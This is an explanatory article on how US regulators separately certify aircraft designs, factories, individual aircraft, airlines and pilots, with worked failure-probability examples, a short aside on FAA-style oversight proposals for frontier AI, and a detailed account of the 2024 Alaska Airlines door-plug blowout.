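# Aircraft Type, Production and Operator Certification, Delegated Authority, and Their Use as a Model for AI Oversight

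## The separate approvals an airliner needs, and who grants them

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government decides whether an aircraft, its maker and its operator are fit to carry the public. Regulators separately approve the design of an airliner, the factory that builds it, each individual aircraft, the airline that operates it and the pilots who fly it. Each approval has its own holder and test, and a regulator can withdraw one while leaving the others in place.

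In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation headed by an Administrator. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, trace the agency's powers to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Congress replaced that act in 1938 and again in 1958, and in 1994 moved the law to Title 49 of the US Code (49 USC). Congress specified in the statute what the FAA must find before issuing a certificate, and left the agency to write the technical standards and procedures, which are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR).

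The FAA's European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approves aircraft designs for the whole EU. National authorities still issue most certificates for individual aircraft and for airlines, so a European airliner usually depends on at least two public bodies, while an American one depends on the FAA.

An airliner that flies internationally needs other countries to recognise its certificates and its crew's licences. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), each member state must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the state where an aircraft is registered. This duty applies only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

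### From drawing board to first passenger flight

Suppose an American company plans to build a new twin-engine jet with 180 seats. Section 44702 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lists nine kinds of certificate that the FAA may issue, including those for airports and repair shops. Five of the nine matter most to this aircraft.

The company first needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a design. The regulator issues it once and amends it when the design changes. The company and the agency begin by settling the certification basis, the list of rules, with their dates, that the design must meet. For an airliner, most of those rules come from 14 CFR part 25. The company and the agency also agree on a means of compliance for each rule, which is the test, analysis or inspection the company will use to show that it has met the rule. Under section 44704 of the U.S. Code, the FAA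 must issue the certificate once it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The finding covers manufacturing because the evidence comes partly from tests of prototypes, and the company must give the FAA a statement of conformity for each prototype it presents for testing. The engines need a separate type certificate, which another company usually holds.

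The manufacturer next needs a production certificate, which approves its quality system for building copies of an approved design at named sites. The procedure is in the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the government's online edition of the rules. A company with a type certificate may start building before it has a production certificate, but the FAA then inspects every aircraft before certifying it, and the company normally has six months to obtain the production certificate. The quality system covers such things as control of suppliers, calibration of measuring equipment and the handling of parts that do not match the drawings. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits the system before it decides. A record attached to the certificate lists the models the company may build, so approval to build one type does not carry over to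 the next.

The first finished jet then needs an airworthiness certificate, which states that the individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The jet's registered owner applies for it. If the jet came from a factory with a production certificate, the owner doesn't have to show anything further, though the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The earlier approvals make this shortcut possible, and it relies heavily on the manufacturer. A manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft that does not conform to the approved design faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft under the same section of the U.S. Code.

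Once the aircraft is legal to fly, an airline still needs an air carrier certificate before it can sell seats on it. The certificate approves the airline's organisation, crews, maintenance and procedures for carrying passengers or cargo. Section 44705 of the U.S. Code requires a finding that the applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". Under the eCFR's *Part 119—Certification*, a new airline applies at least 90 days before it intends to start. It also flies proving tests under the operating rules that would apply if it already had the certificate, which are mostly in 14 CFR part 121. In addition to this safety approval, the airline needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation.

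An airline has only one such certificate, however many types it flies. A companion document, the operations specifications, lists the kinds of flying, routes, airports and aircraft the FAA has authorised. It identifies each aircraft by registration mark and serial number, and the airline may not use an aircraft that isn't listed. An established airline that buys the new jet therefore asks the FAA to amend the document. It must apply at least 90 days ahead because no airline has flown this type before, whereas most other changes require only 15 days.

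The pilots come last in this sequence, though their training starts much earlier. Each needs an airman certificate, which the FAA issues to people it finds qualified and physically able to do the job. Scheduled airline pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate and a rating for the type of jet they fly.

The table lists the approvals in sequence under US law. The last row covers delegated checking, which the FAA uses at several of the earlier steps but which an airliner does not need to fly.

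| What the FAA approves | Certificate | Holder | What suspends or ends it | US statute and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Type certificate | The designing company, or a company that takes the certificate over | Surrender, an FAA order, or an end date set by the FAA | 49 USC 44704(a); 14 CFR parts 21 and 25 |
| Factory | Production certificate | A manufacturer with the type certificate or a licence to use it | Surrender, an FAA order, or an end date set by the FAA | 49 USC 44704(c); 14 CFR part 21 |
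| Individual aircraft | Airworthiness certificate | The registered owner | Surrender, an FAA order, loss of US registration, or maintenance that breaks the rules | 49 USC 44704(d); 14 CFR part 21 |
| Airline | Air carrier certificate, with operations specifications | The airline | Surrender or an FAA order | 49 USC 44705; 14 CFR parts 119 and 121 |
| Pilot | Airman certificate | The individual | An FAA order, for example after a re-examination | 49 USC 44703; 14 CFR part 61 |
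| Checking on the FAA's behalf | Organization Designation Authorization | An approved company | Its expiry date, or an FAA decision to suspend or end it for any reason | 49 USC 44702(d); 14 CFR part 183 |

### Suspension and appeal

Most of these certificates have no expiry date, but the FAA has broad power to review or end them. Under section 44709 of the U.S. Code, it may reinspect an aircraft or a production certificate holder at any time, and may amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. Part 119 similarly lets it inspect or test an airline at any time or place.

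Except in an emergency, the FAA must give the holder its reasons and hear the holder's answer before it acts. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that also investigates accidents. An appeal suspends the order unless the FAA declares an emergency, in which case the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is a real emergency, and the NTSB has five days to answer. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the courts can review its decision.

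The airworthiness certificate stays effective only while mechanics maintain and alter the aircraft according to the rules, so an owner who neglects maintenance can lose the certificate's protection before the FAA issues any order. An airline can also lose the use of part of its authority through inactivity. If it stops a kind of scheduled flying for more than 30 days, it must give the FAA five days' notice before resuming and be available for a full re-examination during that time.

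If the fault is in the aircraft type itself, regulators can also issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying in-service aircraft of that type. It applies to every operator with such aircraft on the regulator's register, and does not affect the airlines' certificates.

### Why the approvals are separate

Even when an aircraft's design is sound, the factory can build it badly or the airline can fly it badly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts specified in the drawings to hold it in place. The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, however, involved flight-control software that was part of the approved design, so more careful assembly would not have removed it.

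The approvals also require different evidence. An engineer can show by calculation and test that a wing will carry a given load, and that finding holds for every wing built to the same design. Whether each wing matches the design depends on suppliers, tools and the habits of a workforce, all of which can change from month to month. An airline's safety depends on its managers and mechanics, whom type certification does not assess. Part 119 requires a large airline to fill five named posts (or equivalents that the FAA accepts), including a director of safety and a chief inspector, and the FAA can refuse an applicant because one of its managers helped bring about the revocation of another airline's certificate.

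Whether an approval can be transferred depends on what it covers. A company can sell or license a type certificate, since the design is the same whoever owns it. An airworthiness certificate goes with the aircraft to its next owner. A production certificate cannot be transferred, because the FAA approved one particular organisation's way of working. Airlines and most holders of production certificates must also maintain a safety management system (SMS), an ongoing process for finding hazards, assessing their risk and checking that the controls work.

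Because the approvals are separate, the regulator can stop one careless airline without grounding a type that other airlines fly safely, or halt deliveries from one factory while the existing fleet keeps flying. But each approval relies on the one before it. The FAA inspector who checks a new jet against its approved design does not reassess the design, and the airline's pilots train from what the manufacturer has told them about it. A mistake in the type certificate therefore passes through every later check, even if each check is done perfectly.

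### When the buyer is abroad

Article 33 covers the airworthiness certificate and crew licences of an airliner that stays on a foreign register. It does not oblige a country to register an aircraft of foreign design, as the United States does when a US airline buys an Airbus. The United States relies on agreements with particular countries or jurisdictions for those cases.

Under part 21, the FAA may issue its own type certificate for an imported design if such an agreement exists and the State of Design certifies the product. The State of Design is the authority responsible for the organisation that designed the product, which for Airbus is EASA. It must certify that it has examined and tested the product and found that it meets either the US airworthiness requirements or its own requirements plus whatever the FAA adds to reach an equivalent level of safety. Each aircraft then needs a statement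 from the State of Manufacture that it conforms to the design and is safe to operate, and the FAA must still make a finding of its own. This process is usually called "mutual recognition", which is slightly misleading because the importing regulator relies on another regulator's work but issues the approval itself.

### Delegation, and why AI policy is interested

Regulators also delegate some of their work to industry by authorising private people or organisations to make certain official findings for them. In US law, this can include issuing the certificate itself. The FAA supervises these delegates, can reverse their decisions, and can withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason.

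Nobody is entitled to a delegation, whereas a company that meets the standards is entitled to its type certificate and can appeal if it loses it. The best-known delegation programme is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside an approved company performs certification functions for the FAA. The unit's members are usually company employees. A finding that the FAA keeps for its own staff is called a retained item.

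People who work on AI policy are interested in aviation certification because AI seems to pose a similar problem. In both fields, a few companies build very complex products, many others use them, and the builders have most of the expertise needed to judge them. An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into text, code or some other output. Its developer is the company that trains it, and a deployer is a company that uses it in a product or workplace; one company can be both. The debate, which produced a call for an FAA-style regime in 2026, is mainly about frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Laws define them by training compute, developer revenue or tested capability. Some proposals favour entity-based regulation, in which rules apply to a company and its practices rather than to a particular model or use. The closest equivalents in aviation are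 production and air carrier certificates. Other proposals would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate.

Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, argue that aviation's strict rules and its habit of certifying new technology make it an ideal place to address the weaknesses of AI. They discuss AI used in aviation, such as software that assists pilots or predicts mechanical failures, so their argument applies only partly to a general-purpose model and the company that trains it. Even in aviation, they found that standards for certifying AI were still being developed. In its first AI roadmap, from 2020, EASA scheduled guidance on fully autonomous machine learning for 2028.

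## How the design of an aircraft is approved and changed

A company seeking a type certificate for a new 180-seat jet must first agree with the FAA on what it has to prove. The agency's engineers follow an internal order, 8110.4C, *Type Certification* (2023), which divides a project into five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation, and work that continues after certification. The phases overlap because different parts of the aircraft reach them at different times.

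### Application and certification basis

The company normally briefs the FAA before it applies and points out anything unusual in the design. The application consists of a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft, basic data and a certification plan. The plan describes the design, the kind of flying the aircraft is meant for, the rules the company thinks apply, and how it intends to show that the design meets each one. For a complex aircraft, the first version of the plan has gaps, which the company fills as it finalizes the design. FAA staff should reject an application if the plan suggests that the company hasn't grasped the size of the job.

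The application date fixes which version of each rule goes into the certification basis. Under part 21, an application for an airliner lasts five years. A company that takes longer must apply again or accept the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued. Once the FAA and the company have agreed on the basis, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project, except to address unsafe features that it has already made other applicants change. This gives the company a stable target, but a new aircraft can enter service under rules that are several years old.

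When existing rules don't adequately cover a new design feature, the FAA writes a special condition, which is an extra rule for one project. In the 1980s, for example, it wrote special conditions for small aircraft with composite main structures, and in 1993 it added suitable standards to the general rules. Updating the general rules can take much longer. The FAA noted in the preamble to *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the airliner rules, that manufacturers had been meeting some of the new flight-control requirements under special conditions since the early 1980s.

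A special condition must set the same level of safety as the existing rules. The FAA may not use one to tighten the rules for a design that contains nothing novel. The agency usually publishes a proposed special condition for public comment.

The FAA can adjust the basis in two other ways. If a design does not literally comply with a rule but has other features that compensate, the FAA can find an "equivalent level of safety". It publishes a memorandum explaining each finding but doesn't ask for public comment. The company can also petition for an exemption, which does involve public comment. To grant one, the FAA must decide that the exemption is in the public interest and that it either would not harm safety or would keep safety at least equal to what the rule provides. When either route would work, the FAA prefers the equivalence finding because it is usually quicker.

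The FAA and the applicant work through difficult questions in documents called issue papers. The FAA's *Order 8110.112* (2010) sets a standard procedure for these papers. Because they can contain company secrets, the public often cannot read the arguments behind the certification basis, although the basis itself is public.

### Showing and finding compliance

The means of compliance for a rule can be a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration that the design is similar to one the FAA has already approved. The FAA publishes advisory circulars describing methods it will accept. A company can propose a different method, but it will have to explain more. By the end of the planning phase, the FAA's team should be satisfied that the plan would show compliance if the company carried it out successfully.

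The team also decides which parts of the project it will examine itself. According to the FAA, heavy workloads limit its staff to examining "a small fraction of the whole", and they leave many of the other findings to delegates. The staff must deal directly with special conditions, equivalence findings and any decision critical to safety.

Many of the tests are physical. Engineers drop the landing gear, load parts of the structure repeatedly to learn how they fatigue, burn cabin materials and shake the airframe. Before the company signs its statement of conformity for a test article, it checks the whole article against the drawings, because testing an article that differs from them may reveal nothing about the design under review. FAA inspectors then repeat as much of that check as they think necessary. The company must also write down the procedure and the pass and fail criteria before the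 test, and the FAA must approve them.

The FAA approves the data an analysis produces, not the method, and it keeps no list of approved formulas or computer codes. Even with a well-established method, the company must show that the results are valid for the problem at hand.

Flight testing happens in two rounds. The company first flies the aircraft under an experimental airworthiness certificate and reports the results. If the FAA accepts the report, it issues a Type Inspection Authorization, and its test pilots repeat some of the flights. The two rounds can be combined for some tests. Part 21 then requires a period of flying to show that the aircraft works reliably. The minimum is 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft, and 150 hours otherwise.

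Meanwhile, the FAA's operations specialists review the manuals and maintenance instructions. A panel of these specialists, the Flight Standardization Board, decides whether pilots will need a new type rating and sets the minimum training. An aircraft can earn a type certificate and still be unacceptable for airline service, and the specialists join the project early to prevent that.

FAA engineers distinguish between showing compliance and finding it. The company shows compliance by writing reports that use evidence to argue that the design meets a particular rule. The FAA finds compliance if it accepts the argument, and it expects the evidence to make the claim overwhelmingly likely. Valid test data may therefore not be enough. For example, if a manufacturer reuses a part from an approved helicopter in a new one, it has to show again that the old test data prove what the new design requires.

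The FAA can choose not to review some of the applicant's data, although it may ask for them at any time. It therefore relies heavily on the applicant's honesty and judgement about what matters. The applicant must sign a statement that it has complied with the rules, and can be penalized for falsifying it. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023) also explains how applicants for airliner certificates should label certain information in their submissions as "safety critical".

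The FAA must also find that no feature makes the design unsafe before it issues the certificate, so it can refuse a design that meets every written rule. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the operating limitations, and the certification basis. FAA staff may agree on a schedule with the company, but they are not allowed to promise a certificate by a fixed date.

### The system safety rule

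Most of the rules in part 25 deal with something specific, such as the strength of a seat, but section 25.1309 applies to nearly all the equipment and systems on an airliner and deals with what happens when they fail. The company lists the ways each system could fail or malfunction and works out the effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. It then puts each "failure condition" in a severity class, and conditions in the more severe classes must be rarer.

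The rule expresses rarity in words. An advisory circular, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, attaches numbers to them, as average probabilities per flight hour.

| Severity class | Effect | Required rarity | Average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | May be probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew; possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
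| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too overloaded to rely on; or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA accidentally dropped this requirement from the text in 1970. Manufacturers kept following it, and the agency restored it in the 2024 revision.

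The figure of one in a billion comes from a target for each system. According to *Normalized Average Probability*, a page on the personal website MathPages, the original aim was for a given system failure to have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. Dividing 1/100 by 10 million gives one in a billion per hour.

A fleet of 1,000 jets that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would log a total of 75 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of occurring in that time. But the limit applies to each condition separately, so if the design had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight catastrophic accidents on average.

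The FAA treats the numerical probability limits as guidelines. The limit for catastrophic failures is "on the order of" one in a billion, and the FAA accepts results up to about three times that figure. It also warns that a calculation showing a design meets the limits may not be enough to show that it complies, because the inputs are uncertain.

### A worked example

Suppose one of the jet's systems relies on a sensor that fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and a false reading could make the aircraft crash. A design with only one sensor would have 10,000 times the allowed failure rate. It would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a crash.

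The company adds a second sensor and designs the system so that it goes wrong only if both sensors fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of what the rule allows.

Now suppose that 1% of sensor failures affect both sensors at once, perhaps because they ice up in the same conditions or share a power supply. One percent of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. The imaginary fleet would have seven or eight crashes from this cause alone.

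Better sensors would not solve the problem. If they failed a tenth as often but still shared 1% of their failures, the rate at which both failed together would be one in a hundred million, which is still too high. With the original sensors, the company would have to show that no more than about 1 failure in 10,000 affects both. A third sensor of the same kind might ice up at the same time as the other two.

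The design fails for another reason. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the company cannot show that they are independent. A shared cause that disables both sensors therefore violates the ban on single failures, however unlikely it is. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because shared causes are easy to overlook and there may be little data on how often they occur.

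The calculation for two sensors also assumed that somebody notices when one of them fails. Suppose instead that the second sensor is a standby, which mechanics test every 1,000 hours, and that its failure stays hidden between tests. By the end of that interval, the chance that the standby has failed is about 1 in 100. The chance of losing both sensors is then one in ten million per hour, the same as in the shared-failure case.

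The 2024 revision was mainly intended to limit hidden failures like this. If two failures could together cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the company must first show that adding more protection is impractical. The combined probability of the hidden failures must then be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the remaining failure must be remote. The overall limit of one in a billion still applies. If the main sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the standby has already failed must therefore stay below about 1 in 10,000, so the standby must be checked every ten flight hours. An automatic test at power-up would be the obvious way to do that.

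The FAA cites the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004 as an example of the problem. It attributes the accident to a hidden failure and one further failure in a thrust reverser system. The FAA later ordered a third lock, so that it would take three failures to cause the same kind of accident.

### Severity and the pilots

The severity class affects the result even more than the number of sensors. If the company classes a false reading as major instead of catastrophic, the limit becomes about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and the ban on single failures no longer applies, so the original one-sensor design passes.

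The choice of class often depends on what the pilots do. A fault that pitches the nose down may destroy the aircraft if the crew do nothing, but may be only a major failure condition if they recognise and correct it within a few seconds. So the company has to predict how a crew will respond to the fault, when several alarms may be sounding.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. Instead, it tells companies to consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight if the situation is complex. If the specialists conclude that pilots will recognise the warning and that the required actions will not overload them, the analysis can assume that the crew always complete those actions successfully.

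This is probably the weakest point in the method. One optimistic judgement about pilots can remove the need for a second sensor without making the arithmetic look any less precise. Boeing relied on such an assumption when it classified the flight-control software on the 737 MAX below catastrophic.

Under the new circular, the company should provide more evidence than that. If the crew may not respond as expected in the time available, the company should work out what would happen to the aircraft and decide which procedures or systems to change. The FAA also wrote the circular because Congress instructed it in 2020 to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

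Software needs a different approach, because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. The FAA classes a mistake in requirements or code as an error, not a failure, although errors can cause failures. Engineers can look for errors in a simple system by testing everything it does, but a complex system has too many possible states to test.

Companies use "development assurance", a disciplined process for checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the finished system meets them. The more severe the effects of a malfunction would be, the more rigorous the process must be. Classing a malfunction as less severe than it is therefore weakens the checks on the software and lowers the reliability target for the hardware.

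### Changing an approved design

Under part 21, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major and go through essentially the same process as a new design.

Only the holder of a type certificate can apply to amend it. Another company that wants to make a major change applies instead for a supplemental type certificate, which approves the alteration and leaves the original certificate with the manufacturer. Firms that convert passenger jets into freighters use this route. A supplemental certificate can cover a whole model or a single aircraft, identified by serial number. For a single aircraft, the FAA doesn't require data detailed enough to reproduce the change accurately.

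Manufacturers also use amended certificates to introduce new versions of existing aircraft, known as derivatives. The 737 MAX, for instance, flies under an amended version of a type certificate the FAA first issued in 1967.

### The changed product rule

Section 21.101 of part 21, the changed product rule, determines how far a derivative aircraft must meet newer rules. The FAA adopted it in 2000. The FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017) describes the evaluations and decisions involved.

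Suppose 15 years after the 180-seat jet enters service, its manufacturer wants to sell a longer version with new engines and electronic flight controls in place of mechanical ones. The FAA first decides whether the change is so extensive that the agency would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again. If so, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

If the change is smaller than that, the changed parts and every area they affect must by default meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. But there are large exceptions. Areas that the change doesn't affect can stay under the older rules. So can an affected area, if meeting the newer rule would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. If the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", the manufacturer can use older rules for the whole change, though generally not rules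 older than those already in the type certificate.

A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration, its principles of construction or the assumptions behind its original certification. The FAA must consider each change together with earlier relevant ones, so that a manufacturer can't avoid the newer rules by splitting a redesign into small steps. Adding electronic flight controls to the longer jet would probably be a significant change. The controls and the areas they affect would then have to meet current rules, while an unaffected cargo door could keep its original certification basis.

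The FAA expects the 2024 limits on hidden failures to enter the certification basis of existing models only through changes that it finds significant. A manufacturer that makes only modest updates to an older model could therefore keep building it for decades without having to meet those limits.

### The case for and against derivatives

The most obvious argument for derivatives is cost, since a manufacturer can reuse data that the FAA has already approved if it shows that the data still apply. Safety is another argument. Once a model has flown for millions of hours, faults that nobody predicted have had time to appear, and engineers can base failure rates on records instead of estimates.

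Airlines also benefit if the Flight Standardization Board finds two versions similar enough for pilots to fly both with the same type rating and a short course on the differences. This saves training time, makes crews easier to schedule, and may prevent mistakes by pilots who move between the two.

Supporters can add that a stricter rule might make flying less safe. If fitting a better engine or warning system meant bringing the whole aircraft up to current standards, a manufacturer might keep selling the old version. This is a good reason to have an exception for impractical changes, but it leaves open how much expense should count as impractical.

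The first argument against certifying derivatives under older rules is that a derivative and an entirely new design can leave the factory in the same week and meet different safety standards, and passengers have no easy way of knowing. Deciding whether a change is significant, and whether a newer rule would contribute materially to safety, also takes judgement, and the company with the most to gain from the decision supplies much of the information.

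Common training also gives the manufacturer a reason to keep the differences between versions small, or to make them seem small. If a new engine changes how the aircraft handles, the manufacturer may add software that makes the aircraft feel like the previous version. The software may be a good solution, but it introduces failure conditions that the older aircraft did not have.

Service experience is good evidence for a part whose role hasn't changed, but much weaker evidence when a derivative aircraft gives the part a new role. Suppose a sensor has supplied a cockpit display for 20 years, and pilots could check a false reading against other instruments. If the derivative's flight controls now act on that reading automatically, a failure that was once minor could be catastrophic, even though the sensor is the same. The changed product rule covers the sensor only if the engineers who list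 the areas affected by the change recognize that the new function depends on it.

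## How factories and finished aircraft are approved

Once the FAA has approved a design, the manufacturer has to show that it can consistently build aircraft that match it. Production errors can begin long after the first delivery, so the FAA keeps inspecting the company for as long as it holds a production certificate.

### What a production certificate covers

A manufacturer must name an accountable manager, who has authority over all its production and is its main contact with the FAA. It must also describe its quality system in writing. Part 21 lists 15 elements of such a system, and the FAA's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2015) explains how a company can satisfy each one. A small firm making simple parts can have a much simpler system than Boeing's.

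Many of the elements concern how parts are handled in the factory. Workers must use current, approved drawings and instructions. Anyone handling a part should be able to tell whether an inspector has accepted it. If a worker adjusts something after it has passed a test, and the adjustment could affect the result, the company should repeat the test. Each complete aircraft normally makes a test flight.

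When a part doesn't match the drawings, a panel called a material review board decides what to do with it. The board may find the part good enough to use as it is, but that changes the approved design, and the FAA must approve the change if it is major. The company must also find out why the fault occurred, audit itself, and deal with "quality escapes", which are faulty products that have already left its quality system.

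The certificate holder is responsible for every part on the aircraft, including those from its suppliers' suppliers, and can't transfer that responsibility by contract. The FAA does not approve suppliers. Its inspectors may visit them and watch their tests, but the agency tells manufacturers not to count those visits as supplier control.

Manufacturers must keep quality records for at least five years, or ten for certain critical components. Insulation, panels and seats cover much of an aircraft's structure during assembly, so a record may later be the only practical evidence that workers fitted a part correctly.

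### Adding a model or a factory

The production limitation record is the list of models attached to a production certificate. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Production limitation record* (2015), it identifies each model and its type certificate number, so a manufacturer that gets approval for a new version of an aircraft must also have this record changed.

On the same day in August 2026, the FAA amended the type certificate to include the 737-7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX, and updated Boeing's production limitation record. The amended certificate confirmed that the design met the rules, and the updated record authorised Boeing to begin production (FAA, 2026). Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737-7* points out that each completed aircraft still needed its own airworthiness certificate before Boeing could deliver it.

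A production certificate also applies to named sites, so Boeing needed further approval to build an existing model in a different factory. It had built the 737 only at Renton, Washington, since 1970. In July 2026 it opened another 737 line, the North Line, at its Everett factory about 40 miles away. According to Boeing (2026), it had never built a single-aisle jet there before.

Boeing designed its new 737 line at Everett to copy the process at Renton, according to *New 737 production line to boost capacity and predictability* (2026). Boeing's production certificate, PC700, already covered larger jets at Everett, but the FAA still wanted evidence from 737s built there. In *North Line team readies Everett for 737 MAX production* (2026), Boeing said it would build the first aircraft slowly, to allow extra checks, and use them to demonstrate conformity to the agency.

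*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the FAA had added the 737 to the certificate for Everett by late November 2026. Boeing still couldn't deliver aircraft from the line or speed it up, because the FAA hadn't finished auditing the line. The 737 design had been flying for years, and none of this required the FAA to review the design again.

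### The certificate for each aircraft

A good factory working from a good design can still produce a jet with a missing part. The airworthiness certificate is meant to catch such cases. It covers the aircraft's condition as well as its match to the design, so an inspector can refuse to certify a jet that a truck dented after assembly.

The inspector can't take a finished airliner apart, so the final inspection covers only what they can see or switch on. They have to rely on production records for the rest, so the certificate is a weaker check on hidden structure than its name suggests.

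Boeing employees used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf, but the agency took over the task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. FAA staff were therefore responsible for certifying the 737 MAX 9 that Boeing delivered to Alaska Airlines in October 2023 without four of its bolts. The FAA began sharing the work with Boeing again in late 2025 and restored the company's authority in July 2026, as Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

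### The blowout on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, that aircraft was climbing through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a panel came out of the left side of the cabin. The sudden loss of pressure blew open the flight-deck door and pulled the shirt off a teenage passenger. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The crew landed back at Portland about 14 minutes later. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

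The panel was a door plug, 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Four bolts stop the plug from moving up and off the fittings that hold it in the fuselage. In *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the NTSB concluded that all four were missing when the aircraft was delivered. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch over successive flights until it came free. A routine preflight inspection would not have revealed the movement. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* adds that a single bolt would have kept the plug in place.

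Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had recorded fitting the bolts at its factory in Wichita, Kansas, on 28 July 2023. The fuselage reached Renton on 31 August. The NTSB used production records, text messages, photographs and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in September 2023 | Event at Renton |
|---|---|
| 1 | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. Workers install insulation in the area the same day, out of the planned order. |
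| 6 | A mechanic working for Spirit records that the rivets are new. Boeing's quality staff find that they are the old ones, painted over. The mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. |
| 8–11 | Spirit calls the rivets acceptable, and Boeing insists on replacements. |
| 17 | Managers discuss opening the plug to reach the rivets. A note in the tracking system warns that any removal needs a written record first. |
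| 18 | The plug is open by 10:53 a.m. Nobody has created the record. |
| 19 | The plug is still open at 5:09 p.m. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows it closed, with no bolts in the three positions visible. |
| 20 | An inspector signs off the job that included the rivet repair. Wall panels already cover the plug. |

Boeing's procedure required a "removal record" whenever workers disturbed something that an inspector had already accepted. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance of the plug and listed the steps for closing it, including a final quality inspection. Without the record, Boeing's production system contained no task for refitting or checking the bolts.

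The inspector who signed off the job on 20 September told investigators that she had checked the paperwork for the rivet repair without looking at the aircraft. Her check could not reveal the problem because the rivet paperwork was complete and there was none for the plug.

Investigators never established who opened or closed the door plug. Boeing's door team had 24 members, but one man with about 25 years' experience usually handled plugs, and he was on leave on the days it was opened and closed. No member of the team was on duty when somebody closed it. Everyone who gave a statement denied knowing who had done the work.

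The day after the accident, the FAA barred 737-9s from flying until operators had inspected their plugs. Every other aircraft inspected had the bolts. The approved drawings also included them, but Boeing had left them out of the aircraft used for flight 1282. Together, these facts are good evidence that the approved design was not at fault.

A better design might still have prevented the accident, because workers could push the plug shut without any bolts and it would look closed. Making a part hard to install wrongly is often more reliable than telling workers to be careful. The NTSB recommended that Boeing finish certifying an improved design, and that the FAA then require airlines to modify the aircraft already in service.

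### Why Boeing's procedure failed

The NTSB's main finding was that Boeing had not given its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal procedure. The written procedure was more than 50 pages long and described more cases in which workers could skip the removal process than cases in which they needed it. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. A Boeing executive told investigators that the company had responded to mistakes by clarifying the text or adding to it, which made the procedure steadily more complicated.

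Boeing had repeated warnings about the procedure. Sixteen regulatory cases between 2018 and 2023 involved problems with it, and Boeing had voluntarily disclosed nine of those cases. The company also sent employees 12 alerts about the procedure from 2020 to 2023. One, a reminder to document removals, went out eight weeks before somebody opened the plug.

The workforce had also changed. Boeing built about 52 of the jets a month before 2018 and fewer than ten during the worst of the pandemic. It then hired quickly to raise output again, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from nearly half to 25–30%. Boeing's head of quality knew of no formal assessment of the risks this created. The company had a voluntary safety management system but had not fully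 extended it to the 737 line.

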